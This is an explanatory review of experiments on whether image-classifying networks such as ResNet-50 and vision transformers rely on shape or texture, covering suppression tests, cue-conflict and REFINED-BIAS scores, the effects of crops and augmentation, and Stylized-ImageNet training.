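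It is unclear whether local shape or texture accounts for more of the difference between the network and people. The gap in relative accuracy between people and the standard ResNet-50 is 49 percentage points for local shape and 18 for texture, which suggests that local shape is the main difference. But the network lost about three times as much accuracy as people did from the shuffle, and about ten times as much from the filter. The second ratio is unreliable because people lost only 2 per cent from the filter and the statistical tests included only four observers, but the filter still substantially reduced the network's accuracy.

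Texture also matters more when the classes are more alike. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the filter reduced a ResNet-50's average relative accuracy to 62 per cent, compared with 80 per cent on the 16 categories. We would expect this if a network can tell a dog from a boat without the details of the coat but needs them to tell one breed from another. The 6 × 6 shuffle reduced the average to 24 per cent, and it lowered accuracy more than the filter did for 88 per cent of the classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls, which are easy to identify by their surface.

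### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Style transfer recombines object shapes and textures, so it is hard to apply to images of farmland or tissue slices, while suppression works on any image. The project began as an attempt to compare networks trained on everyday photographs with those trained on satellite images, according to *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where three of the four researchers work.

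Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets of each kind and rescaled the results so that guessing scored 0 and accuracy on unaltered images scored 1. They found three different patterns:

- On everyday photographs, shuffling did by far the most damage, and the effects of filtering and greyscale were small.
- On medical images, removing colour caused a large drop on most datasets. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Filtering did moderate damage on tissue slides and blood cells but little on images of skin and retinas.
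- On satellite images, filtering caused a large drop on all five datasets, and greyscale also did noticeable damage. Shuffling mattered less than it did for photographs.

These differences suggest that the training images strongly influence which cues a network uses, since the architecture was the same throughout. A farm or a residential area is largely a repeated pattern, so texture is a good guide to its class.

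But the networks also had different training histories. Those for the smaller photograph datasets were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. When Burgert and colleagues trained the photograph networks from scratch, they became more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour. When the team pretrained the satellite networks on ImageNet, the damage from removing texture or colour shrank by up to 20 per cent. The overall patterns remained, so pretraining explains only part of the difference.

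Some of the apparent reliance on texture in satellite images may also be reliance on very small shapes. A car in these images may be only a few pixels wide, so a filter that smooths fur in a photograph of a cat could erase the whole car.

### What the shuffle removes and what the filter leaves

The conclusion about local shape holds only if the shuffle removes shape and leaves texture intact, but it leaves only fine textures intact. In a 6 × 6 grid, about two thirds of all possible 9-pixel squares lie entirely within one tile and survive the shuffle. Of 33-pixel squares, the size of the largest BagNet patches, only about 2 per cent do. A network that identified a leopard by spots spaced 30 pixels apart would do badly on the shuffled image, and its errors would look like reliance on local shape.

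The 3 × 3 shuffle has the opposite problem. People kept 97 per cent of their accuracy, probably because the large tiles still contained recognisable parts and there were only 16 categories. A network could therefore score high on this test whether or not it uses the arrangement of parts in an intact photograph.

Shuffling also creates false edges where unrelated tiles meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied a two-pixel-wide strip along each join in the shuffled image and laid these strips over the unshuffled original. The table compares relative accuracy on these images with accuracy after shuffling.

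| Network and grid | False edges only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard, 4 × 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard, 8 × 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern, 4 × 4 | 87% | 84% |
| ResNet-50, modern, 8 × 8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXt V2, 8 × 8 | 91% | 35% |

The full shuffle always did more damage than the strips, so false edges are not the whole explanation. But the strips did about half as much damage as the full 8 × 8 shuffle to the standard ResNet-50, and most of as much in both tests of the modern ResNet-50. They hardly affected ConvNeXt V2. Burgert and colleagues point out that the strips also interrupt real contours, so this control may overstate the effect of false edges. Even so, the networks may differ in the main comparison partly because some tolerate lines across a picture better than others.

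The bilateral filter leaves some texture behind. It preserves large differences in colour, so it smooths a plain coat much more than a zebra's stripes. Networks that do well on filtered images could still be using high-contrast textures like these.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that suppression reduces a cue without fully removing it, that shape and texture depend on each other, and that the transformations can introduce artefacts. They also note that brief exposures and a fixed list of categories do not capture the full range of human vision, and that they did not separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

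### A reply that compares equal amounts of damage

Even if each transformation affected only its target cue, a larger fall in accuracy would not prove that the network relies more on that cue, because a strong shuffle might destroy more useful information than a mild filter. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* and propose a way to compare the two.

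The four checking scores cannot solve the problem because they do not measure how much information about the category is lost. For example, moving a photograph of a cat five pixels to the side greatly lowers its shape scores, since its edges no longer line up with those in the original, but the cat is just as recognisable.

Jiang and colleagues instead measure how well the categories stay apart. They describe each image by the strength of patterns of different sizes and orientations in 21 regions: the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths. The descriptions come from fixed formulas, not from a trained network. They then find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered photographs. In this space, the separation is

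$$J=\frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}},$$

and the damage done by a transformation, which they call the Semantic Degradation Index, is

$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

If blurring reduces $J$ from 4 to 3, the index is 0.25. A distortion that also reduces $J$ to 3 counts as equally damaging, so a network that loses more accuracy from the blur than from the distortion would be relying more on texture.

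Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to suppress texture. To suppress shape, they replaced the shuffle with grid distortion, which stretches and bends the image smoothly without cutting it into tiles. They tested five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet across a wide range of blur and distortion strengths. At similar values of the index, all five kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. This reverses the earlier ranking and supports the view that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

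Matching the damage may not have caused the reversal, because the transformations changed too. Before any matching, four of the five networks did worse under blur than under distortion at one pair of settings that Jiang and colleagues chose to illustrate the two transformations. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64 per cent of its accuracy under blur and 72 per cent under distortion. Applying the index to the original shuffle and bilateral filter would separate the effect of matching from that of the new transformations.

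The new transformations are also more favourable to the texture explanation. Grid distortion bends an ear's contour without breaking it, so a network that relies on local shape may still recognise the ear. Gaussian blur weakens contours as well as texture. In the example settings, it reduced the match between brightness changes in the original and altered images to 0.57, where 1 means no damage. Some of the accuracy lost to blur may therefore come from damage to local shape.

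The index has its own weakness, because Jiang and colleagues found the best separating combinations from up to 512 components using only 800 photographs, then measured the original separation on the same photographs. With so many components, the fit could exploit accidental differences between these images, and an alteration could lower the estimated separation by disturbing those differences. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends. Jiang and colleagues say their conclusion depends on the transformations, networks, dataset and features they used.

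The objection to the original comparison still applies. The 6 × 6 shuffle caused a larger loss in the standard ResNet-50 than the bilateral filter did (72 per cent against 20 per cent). This does not establish that local shape matters more to the network than texture, because nobody has shown that the two transformations remove equal amounts of useful information.

### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues' REFINED-BIAS dataset isolates a single cue in each image instead of removing one cue from a photograph. This avoids the mixed and hidden cues that they criticise in cue-conflict images.

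The dataset has ten categories that people can recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they can recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each category has 300 images. To make a shape image, Kim and colleagues separate the object from its background, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearrange them to avoid visible grid lines.

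People identified 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures in these images, compared with 78 and 42 per cent in the cue-conflict images. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet averaged 46 per cent on shapes and 63 per cent on textures, with all 1,000 classes allowed as answers.

The score gives partial credit when the correct class is near the top of a network's ranking. If the correct class of image $i$ has rank $r_i$, the network's sensitivity to a cue is the average reciprocal rank over the $N$ images with that cue:

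$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{r_i}.$$

If a network ranks the correct label first for a shape image of a clock and fourth for one of an hourglass, its shape sensitivity over the two images is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625. Its ordinary accuracy is 50 per cent. If the hourglass label dropped to hundredth place, accuracy would stay the same, but sensitivity would fall to 0.505.

Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. If the same network has a texture sensitivity of 0.5, its texture preference is 0.5/1.125, or 0.44.

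On this dataset, Kim and colleagues obtained a texture preference of 0.49 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. The sensitivities in their table give 0.50, but either figure means that the network uses the dataset's two kinds of image about equally well.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 0.10 | 0.80 |
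| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The BagNet results are a useful check on the method. When these networks can use only small patches, they recognise the textures well but few of the shapes. Their shape sensitivity rises as the patches grow, as expected if the shape images require information from larger regions.

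ResNet-50's balanced score of 0.49 is compatible with its preference for texture on cue-conflict images. A network can recognise a clock from its contours and a strawberry from its surface, yet follow the texture when the two cues conflict in one picture. Kim and colleagues present the score as consistent with the finding that ResNet-50 does not rely strongly on texture, but it measures how well the network can use each cue alone, not how much accuracy it would lose without that cue in an ordinary photograph.

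The figure also depends on the choice of categories. The shapes and textures come from different objects, so replacing the strawberries with something harder to recognise would lower the texture preference even if the network stayed the same. White contours on black also look less like photographs than patches of real surfaces do, which may lower the shape scores. Kim and colleagues add that their shape images may not fully capture three-dimensional form, and that no one can yet remove every trace of shape from a texture.

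### Local shape or texture?

Some conclusions hold whichever method researchers use. ResNet-50 can recognise some objects from contours alone, so it can use shape. With standard training, it is also more easily disrupted than people are when small-scale detail is shuffled or filtered. These results don't establish that it relies on global shape, because the contour images in REFINED-BIAS contain both the whole object's outline and the shapes of its parts.

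Researchers disagree about whether the small-scale detail is local shape or texture partly because they define the terms differently. Geirhos and colleagues counted as texture even the pieces of contour that style transfer copied. Burgert and colleagues in effect define texture as what a smoothing filter removes and local shape as what a fine shuffle breaks. Kim and colleagues define texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat.

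A honeycomb would get different labels under these definitions. Kim and colleagues class it as a texture because its cells repeat. But the cell walls can have strong edges that survive a bilateral filter, and a 6 × 6 shuffle breaks any cell that crosses a cut. A network that recognised the honeycomb from its cells could therefore seem to rely on local shape in the suppression test, while relying on texture by Kim and colleagues' definition.

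Other disagreements are about facts rather than terminology, such as whether a network would still recognise a cat without the fine detail of its fur, or with its ears intact but in the wrong place. Experiments could settle such questions more directly by varying the size, contrast and repetition of a pattern separately.

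## Where the texture preference comes from

ImageNet-trained convolutional networks usually classify the original cue-conflict images by texture, although the strength of this preference depends on the background, and some of the "texture" may be local shape. The cause could be the architecture, the learning rule, the photographs or how they are cropped. Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith varied several of these separately in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They scored their networks on these same cue-conflict images, so the difference between two networks' scores is more informative than either score alone.

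### When shape is the label

If convolutional networks had trouble learning shape, they would need more images or more training to learn shape than texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture varied separately, using either shape or texture as the label.

Their clearest test used Navon figures, which the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s. Each figure is a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. The shape and texture tasks have the same 26 possible answers, and a perfect learner would do equally well on both. The researchers made 3,250 figures, tilted them by up to 45 degrees, and tested the shape task on figures whose small letters were missing from the training set.

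Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less time to learn the large ones. A BagNet limited to 17-pixel patches did better on the small letters, as expected if the large ones require information from a wider region. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith conclude that texture bias seems to come from training on ImageNet rather than from the networks' inductive biases.

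The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. In the shape task, the small letters did not predict the label, so the experiment could not show which cue the network prefers when both do. The result does show that these networks can learn shape easily, which matters because they tend to rely on the more available cue when both predict the label. But recognising a small S also requires shape, so the result may not apply to textures such as fur. A closer test would train the networks on figures whose large and small letters both predict the label, then test them on figures with the small letters swapped.

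### What random crops contribute

Random crops usually show a cat's fur but often cut off part of its outline, which makes shape a less reliable cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith measured the effect by training four networks with random crops and again with a fixed centre crop. Each cell of the table gives the figure for random crops first, then the figure for centre crops.

| Network | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
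|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.4% → 19.3% | 41.8% → 32.1% | 28.2% → 37.5% | 56.4% → 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 7.6% → 10.7% | 60.1% → 57.1% | 11.2% → 15.8% | 71.8% → 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% → 16.3% | 48.4% → 41.1% | 19.5% → 28.4% | 76.6% → 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 15.1% → 19.8% | 50.2% → 51.2% | 23.1% → 27.9% | 80.3% → 77.3% |

Shape bias rose in all four networks. On 1,200 images, ResNet-50 gave about 55 more shape answers and 88 fewer texture answers, so its higher score does not just reflect worse texture recognition. In Inception-ResNet v2, the increase came entirely from extra shape answers. The change also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.0 to 9.3 percentage points.

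In a further experiment, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith kept random crops but raised their minimum area from 8 per cent to as much as 64 per cent of the image. As the minimum area increased, ResNet-50's shape bias rose and its ImageNet accuracy fell. This makes it more likely that crop size matters, rather than some other difference between random and centre crops.

Using centre crops instead of random crops weakens the texture preference but does not remove it. With centre crops, ResNet-50 still classified by texture in 72 per cent of the cases where its answer matched either cue, only 29 per cent of the way from its original score to an even split. It gave mostly shape answers only when the researchers combined larger crops with strong colour distortion, blur and noise. These results do not fit the claim, sometimes made in informal discussions, that more natural crops would reliably make the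 network learn shape. The same discussions say that the network has to use texture because random crops are generally too small to contain a persistent shape. But the standard method draws the crop area uniformly between 8 and 100 per cent of the picture, so the average crop covers 54 per cent and fewer than one in five covers less than a quarter.

The CORnets, which researchers designed to resemble the primate visual pathway, also generally prefer texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested three of them and measured shape biases of 14.9, 20.3 and 36.7 per cent. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) also found that CORnet-S, which scored 20.3 per cent, behaved much like ResNet-50 on these images. The same account cites the texture preference of a network of this kind as evidence against blaming convolution, but the CORnets are themselves convolutional networks, so their preference cannot rule out convolution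 as a cause.

### Training without class labels

ImageNet's labels could also favour texture, because a network has to separate 120 breeds of dog with similar shapes. If this were the main cause, networks trained without the labels should have a much weaker preference for texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared several such training objectives:

- Rotation prediction turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to identify the angle.
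- The exemplar objective trains the network to represent altered copies of the same photograph similarly.
- BigBiGAN trains the network together with an image generator.
- SimCLR also trains the network to give similar representations to altered copies of a photograph, using random crops, colour distortion and blur.

After this training, the researchers froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers on ImageNet's labels so the network could name the objects. They also trained a ResNet-50 with class labels throughout, using SimCLR's augmentations and training schedule. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

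| Training | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% | 75.8% |
| Rotation prediction | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| Exemplar | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% | 41.8% |
| BigBiGAN | 17.7% | 37.7% | 31.9% | 55.4% |
| SimCLR | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% | 69.2% |
| Class labels, SimCLR's augmentations | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% | 76.3% |

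SimCLR showed considerably less texture bias than ordinary training. The augmentations, perhaps helped by the longer training, explain this difference better than the absence of labels does, because training on class labels with the same augmentations (last row) gave a slightly higher shape bias and many more shape answers than SimCLR did.

Rotation prediction might discourage texture because many textures look much the same at any angle and so are useless for the task. But ResNet-50's shape match hardly changed, at 14.2 per cent with rotation training and 13.5 per cent without it, so its higher shape bias came almost entirely from giving fewer texture answers. AlexNet gave more shape answers after rotation training, and its shape match rose from 17.5 to 21.6 per cent.

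Training the final layers on ImageNet labels could have introduced a texture preference that the frozen layers lacked. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith checked this by classifying each cue-conflict image according to the five images with the most similar activations in the frozen network. With a ResNet-50 trained on class labels, this method matched the texture for 60.5 per cent of images and the shape for 4.3 per cent. After rotation training, the figures were 42.7 and 3.3 per cent. The frozen layers therefore already favoured texture, and rotation training hardly changed the ratio of texture matches to shape matches.

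Higher learning rates also produced more shape answers and a higher shape bias in a separate set of ResNet-50s trained on 16 broad categories. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suggest that larger steps add noise to training, much as augmentation adds noise to the images. If so, changing only the optimiser's settings can shift the preference for texture.

### Shape information that does not reach the answer

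A network can represent an object's shape internally without using it to classify the object. To look for shape information, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained with centre crops, then trained a linear classifier to identify the shape or texture of cue-conflict images from one layer's activations. Chance accuracy was 6.25 per cent.

The classifier identified 77.9 per cent of the shapes and 65.6 per cent of the textures from the output of AlexNet's last convolutional stage. For ResNet-50, it identified 66.2 per cent of the shapes and 80.9 per cent of the textures. ResNet-50's own answers matched the shape for only 15.7 per cent of the images, so much of the shape information in its last convolutional layer did not determine its answers.

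Global average pooling loses some of the shape information because it discards the positions of the responses, and this lowers the classifier's accuracy for shape. In AlexNet, which has no such pooling step, this accuracy falls in the fully connected layers instead.

These results show where information is lost but do not establish that pooling causes the texture preference. Pooling averages each feature map over 49 positions, so the linear classifier had 49 times as many inputs when it used features from before pooling as when it used features from after. The classifier was also trained to predict shape, whereas ResNet-50's final layer was trained to predict ImageNet labels, for which texture may have been enough.

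Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, traced the two cues through ResNet-50 with a different method. They redrew photographs in five textures and correlated each unit's responses across pairs of images. If a unit responds similarly to the same cat in two textures, and differently to a car, its responses carry information about shape. They measured texture information the same way, using pairs of different objects in the same texture. From these correlations, they estimated the share of a layer's units that encode each cue.

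The shape share rose from 12.5 per cent in the network's first stage to 17.0 per cent in its last, while the texture share fell from 42.2 to 33.8 per cent. Most of the shape information appeared in the first few passes through the training set. Training the network on Stylized-ImageNet instead raised the shape share in the last stage to 26.2 per cent but hardly changed the first three stages. The training images therefore mainly affected how the later layers used early features that were similar in both cases.

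The percentages are less meaningful than these trends. Islam and colleagues define shape as an object's silhouette, yet their method assigns 276 of the 2,048 final units to shape in a BagNet with 9-pixel patches, where no unit can respond to a whole silhouette. The figure for ResNet-50 is 349. The method probably counts local shape too, because two versions of the same photograph share local contours as well as a silhouette.

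### Attention instead of convolution

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version, trained the same way, in which local attention replaced every convolution. A convolutional filter has fixed weights, whereas attention weights depend on the contents of the patch and the relative positions within it. Shape bias was 23.2 per cent with convolution and 20.2 per cent with attention, so fixed filters do not seem to be responsible for the texture preference.

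The network in this experiment was still local, since each attention unit drew on a 7 × 7 neighbourhood. It also kept ResNet-50's overall layout. A standard vision transformer differs much more from ResNet-50, because its attention covers the whole image from the first layer.

Most comparisons find a stronger shape bias in vision transformers. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) compared four of them with a ResNet-50 trained on the same two sets of ImageNet photographs. The transformers had a higher shape bias, and additional training with altered images raised it in both kinds of network. But even the smaller transformers had more than three times as many weights as the ResNet, so the comparison did not control for network size.

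In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared two networks of similar size, a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights and the transformer DeiT-S with about 22 million. After 100 passes through ImageNet, the two had almost the same accuracy, 76.9 and 76.8 per cent, but DeiT-S was 4.7 percentage points more accurate on Stylized-ImageNet. DeiT-S had been trained with a different optimiser and stronger augmentation, but after further experiments, Bai and colleagues attributed most of the transformer's advantage on unfamiliar images to its architecture and found that other changes to the training had only small effects.

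Another of their tests shows how easily a difference in training can look like a difference in architecture. An attacker pasted patches of texture over up to a tenth of each image to cause errors. The transformer DeiT-S classified 47.7 per cent of the images correctly, and ResNet-50 only 19.7 per cent. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with two of the transformer's augmentations, including one that pastes pieces of one photograph into another, its accuracy rose to 52.4 per cent. In the suppression tests, too, a modern training recipe could bring a ResNet-50 close to an ordinary transformer on finely shuffled images.

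Augmentation does not seem to explain the whole difference between convolutional networks and transformers on cue-conflict images. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) trained a small transformer and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with several kinds of augmentation, and the ResNet-50s had a much lower shape bias than the transformers. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) also found a higher shape bias in a transformer than in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network with similar ImageNet accuracy.

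The order can reverse on other data or with other measures. *Harnessing Synthetic Datasets* (2023) trained ResNets and transformers on Tiny ImageNet and compared their activations for similar images instead of their answers. The ResNets had the larger shape bias, whether or not they were trained with class labels. Among the transformers, those that divided images into smaller patches had a higher shape bias.

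*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether small classifiers could tell objects from their backgrounds using transformers' internal activations. For several models, the classifiers still worked when the textures were random. The paper presents this as support for a stronger shape bias in recent models, but the experiment shows only that shape information is present in the activations. Shape can also be decoded from ResNet-50, even though it classifies mostly by texture.

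### Very large filters

If a wide view of the image favours shape, a convolutional network with larger filters should have a higher shape bias. In *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built RepLKNet, a network with filters up to 31 positions wide. Enlarging the filters widens the effective receptive field much faster than adding layers does. By the formula for equal weights and a stride of 1, one filter 31 positions wide spreads its influence as widely as 120 layers of filters 3 positions wide.

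The difference was also large in trained networks. Half of the measured influence on a central unit came from a rectangle covering 3.9 per cent of the image in ResNet-152 and 43.2 per cent in RepLKNet.

RepLKNet had a much higher shape bias than a version with 3 × 3 filters, which scored very close to ResNet-152. RepLKNet also scored higher than Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. Ding and colleagues conclude that shape bias depends more on the effective receptive field than on attention. This would explain why local attention made little difference in ResNet-50, and why transformers with global attention usually score higher.

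The comparison with Swin is the better controlled of the two. The networks have similar layouts, sizes and ImageNet accuracy, and Ding and colleagues trained RepLKNet for 300 passes to make the comparison fair. They say they trained the version with 3 × 3 filters for only 120 passes. In one of Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's experiments, longer training raised shape bias from 55.2 to 62.2 per cent, so filter size may not explain the whole gap between the two RepLKNets. A later paper, *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024), nevertheless claims that simply enlarging the filters raises shape bias.

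Kim and colleagues found that Swin was more sensitive to shape than a standard vision transformer on REFINED-BIAS, which uses separate images for shape and texture. On cue-conflict images, however, Swin had the lower shape preference. Combining local detail into larger forms may help a network recognise a clean contour, while seeing a wide area from the start may help more when texture covers the picture. The receptive-field explanation therefore applies to the preference on cue-conflict images, but not necessarily to the ability to recognise shapes in general.

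### Size and training data

Greater scale does not affect shape bias consistently. Among 16 convolutional networks that Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained with the same settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias (a correlation of 0.66). But AlexNet, which is far less accurate than ResNet-50, has a higher shape bias under the same cropping method. With ResNet-50, the training changes that raised shape bias often lowered accuracy, so choosing a more accurate architecture and training a network to be more accurate can affect shape bias differently.

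*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that combine an image network with a language model and answer questions about pictures. In one family, enlarging the language model from 7 billion to 34 billion weights had little effect on shape bias, which went from 59.2 to 56.0 per cent.

The study also compared CLIP models, which were trained on images paired with text. A CLIP ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 20.8 per cent, and a large CLIP vision transformer about 60 per cent. The ResNet's low score shows that training on images with text is not enough by itself to give a network a strong shape bias. The transformer was also much larger, so the gap between the two does not measure the effect of attention alone. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a CLIP transformer's shape bias was only 32.1 per cent, so transformers can also acquire a preference for texture from ImageNet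 training.

### The data or the network?

Experiments that change only the data or only the inductive biases can explain a difference between two networks. Some people object to asking which matters more, because a network cannot learn anything without both, and they are right about a single network. Similarly, nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width, but if two rectangles have the same width, only their heights can explain a difference in area.

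Architecture affects shape bias more than the slogan "the data, not the network" implies. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained AlexNet and VGG-16 with the same settings and random crops, the networks' shape biases differed by 17 percentage points. Switching to centre crops changed no network's score by more than 9.3 points. The evidence for the data comes from the combined training changes, which raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 62.2 per cent, a larger effect than any of their changes of architecture had. Which factor has the larger effect therefore depends on which architectures and training changes an experiment includes.

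The effects of architecture and training images can also depend on each other. For example, ResNet-50's lead over the BagNets is much larger on Stylized-ImageNet than on ImageNet, because combining distant parts of an image is more useful when the training images make local texture unreliable. Someone who changed only the architecture on ImageNet, or only the images with a BagNet, would underestimate the effect the two changes can have together.

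"The data" is also a loose description of what Hermann, Chen and Kornblith changed, because their ImageNet experiments used the same photographs and altered how the network received them. If random crops make the outline less predictive than the fur, a network that follows the fur may be using the better cue, with no inductive bias towards texture. ResNet-50 still preferred texture with centre crops, but these experiments did not measure how well shape and texture each predict the label in the photographs. The remaining preference could therefore come from the photographs, the network's inductive bias or both.

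## Training changes that try to shift the preference

If ResNet-50 relies on texture because texture is useful for classifying ImageNet photographs, training that makes texture less useful should push it towards shape. Researchers have tried this by altering the images, the labels and the network itself. Shape bias is fairly easy to raise, but the score can rise because the network gives more shape answers or just because it gives fewer texture answers. Raising shape bias also often lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs.

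### Painting over the texture

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by giving each ImageNet photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. One cat might have thick oil strokes and another a pale wash, so texture no longer helps to identify the class, but most of the outline remains.

They used a fast form of style transfer called adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN. A trained network converts the photograph and the painting into feature maps. The method then replaces each activation $F$ in one of the photograph's maps with

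$$F'=\sigma_p\,\frac{F-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}+\mu_p ,$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of that map for the photograph, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are those for the painting. Suppose the photograph's map has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the painting's has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. An activation of 3 then becomes 8. Activations that were above average stay above average at the same positions, which preserves the layout, but the typical strength of each pattern now comes from the painting. Another network turns the adjusted maps back into a picture.

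Geirhos and colleagues made the Stylized-ImageNet training images with AdaIN and the cue-conflict test images with a slower method that adjusts the pixels step by step. Kihara and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the two sets as products of the same procedure. But both methods give photographs a painted look, so a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet may still benefit from familiarity with such pictures.

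Training an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for 60 epochs on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent, not far below the human score of 96 per cent. The architecture can therefore support a preference for either texture or shape. The training also lowered top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1 to 60.2 per cent.

Training on stylised images carried over to photographs much better than training on photographs carried over to stylised images. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a top-5 accuracy of 82.6 per cent on ordinary photographs, whereas a network trained only on photographs reached 16.4 per cent on stylised ones. Some of the first network's accuracy may come from its earlier training on ImageNet.

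### When ordinary photographs return

To recover the lost accuracy, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on both datasets together for 45 passes. They then fine-tuned it, training for another 60 passes on ImageNet alone from a lower starting learning rate. Kim and colleagues later measured how much of the shape preference survived. The table combines their scores with the original accuracies. The shape bias for Stylized-ImageNet alone comes from Geirhos and colleagues, and the two sensitivities come from REFINED-BIAS, which tests shape and texture in separate images.

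| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 76.1% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | – | – | 60.2% |
| Both together | 36.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 74.6% |
| Both together, then ImageNet | 22.9% | 0.68 | 0.54 | 76.7% |

Joint training kept only about a quarter of the rise in shape bias, and fine-tuning removed almost all of what was left. Geirhos and colleagues named the fine-tuned network Shape-ResNet and pointed out that it was more accurate than the standard network. But it prefers texture about as strongly as the standard network on their own cue-conflict images, so a stronger preference for shape cannot explain its higher accuracy.

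The likely reason is that texture still predicts the label in ordinary photographs, which make up half of the combined dataset. When the network can classify a photograph of a cat confidently from the fur, the gradient for the outline shrinks as it did before. The network may also learn to treat painted and unpainted pictures differently. During fine-tuning, texture is useful in every image, so the original incentive to rely on it returns in full.

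Some effect of the earlier training does seem to have lasted. The fine-tuned network recognised contour images better than the standard network, with a sensitivity of 0.68 against 0.56, even though it had gone back to following texture when shape and texture conflicted. A network therefore seems able to learn to use shape without preferring it. The evidence is thin because it comes from one network of each kind, and the contour images are white lines on black, which may be easier for a network that has trained on artwork.

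### Colour distortion, blur, noise and larger crops

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith looked for image changes that are closer than paintings to the variation people see in daily life. They tested each change separately by training a ResNet-50 with that change applied to half of the images.

Adding random noise raised shape bias the most, from 19.5 to 30.7 per cent. Colour distortion raised it to 25.8 per cent and blur to 25.2 per cent. Rotating images by quarter turns had no effect, and cutting out part of the image had little. Noise and blur both damage fine detail more than large contours, which would explain why they make a network less dependent on texture.

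The shape-bias score needs checking because it can rise when a network gives fewer texture answers, even if it gives no more shape answers. Training with a Sobel filter, which keeps mainly edges, raised the score to 24.8 per cent, but shape match rose only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent, while texture match fell from 48.4 to 38.9 per cent. The drop in texture match alone would have raised the score to 23.1 per cent.

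The researchers then combined the most useful changes. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
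| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes to 75% of images instead of 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| 270 passes instead of 90 | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Here the network's shape answers rose from about 140 to 460 on the 1,200 scored images, while its texture answers fell from about 581 to 280. The share of images on which it chose neither category stayed close to 40 per cent.

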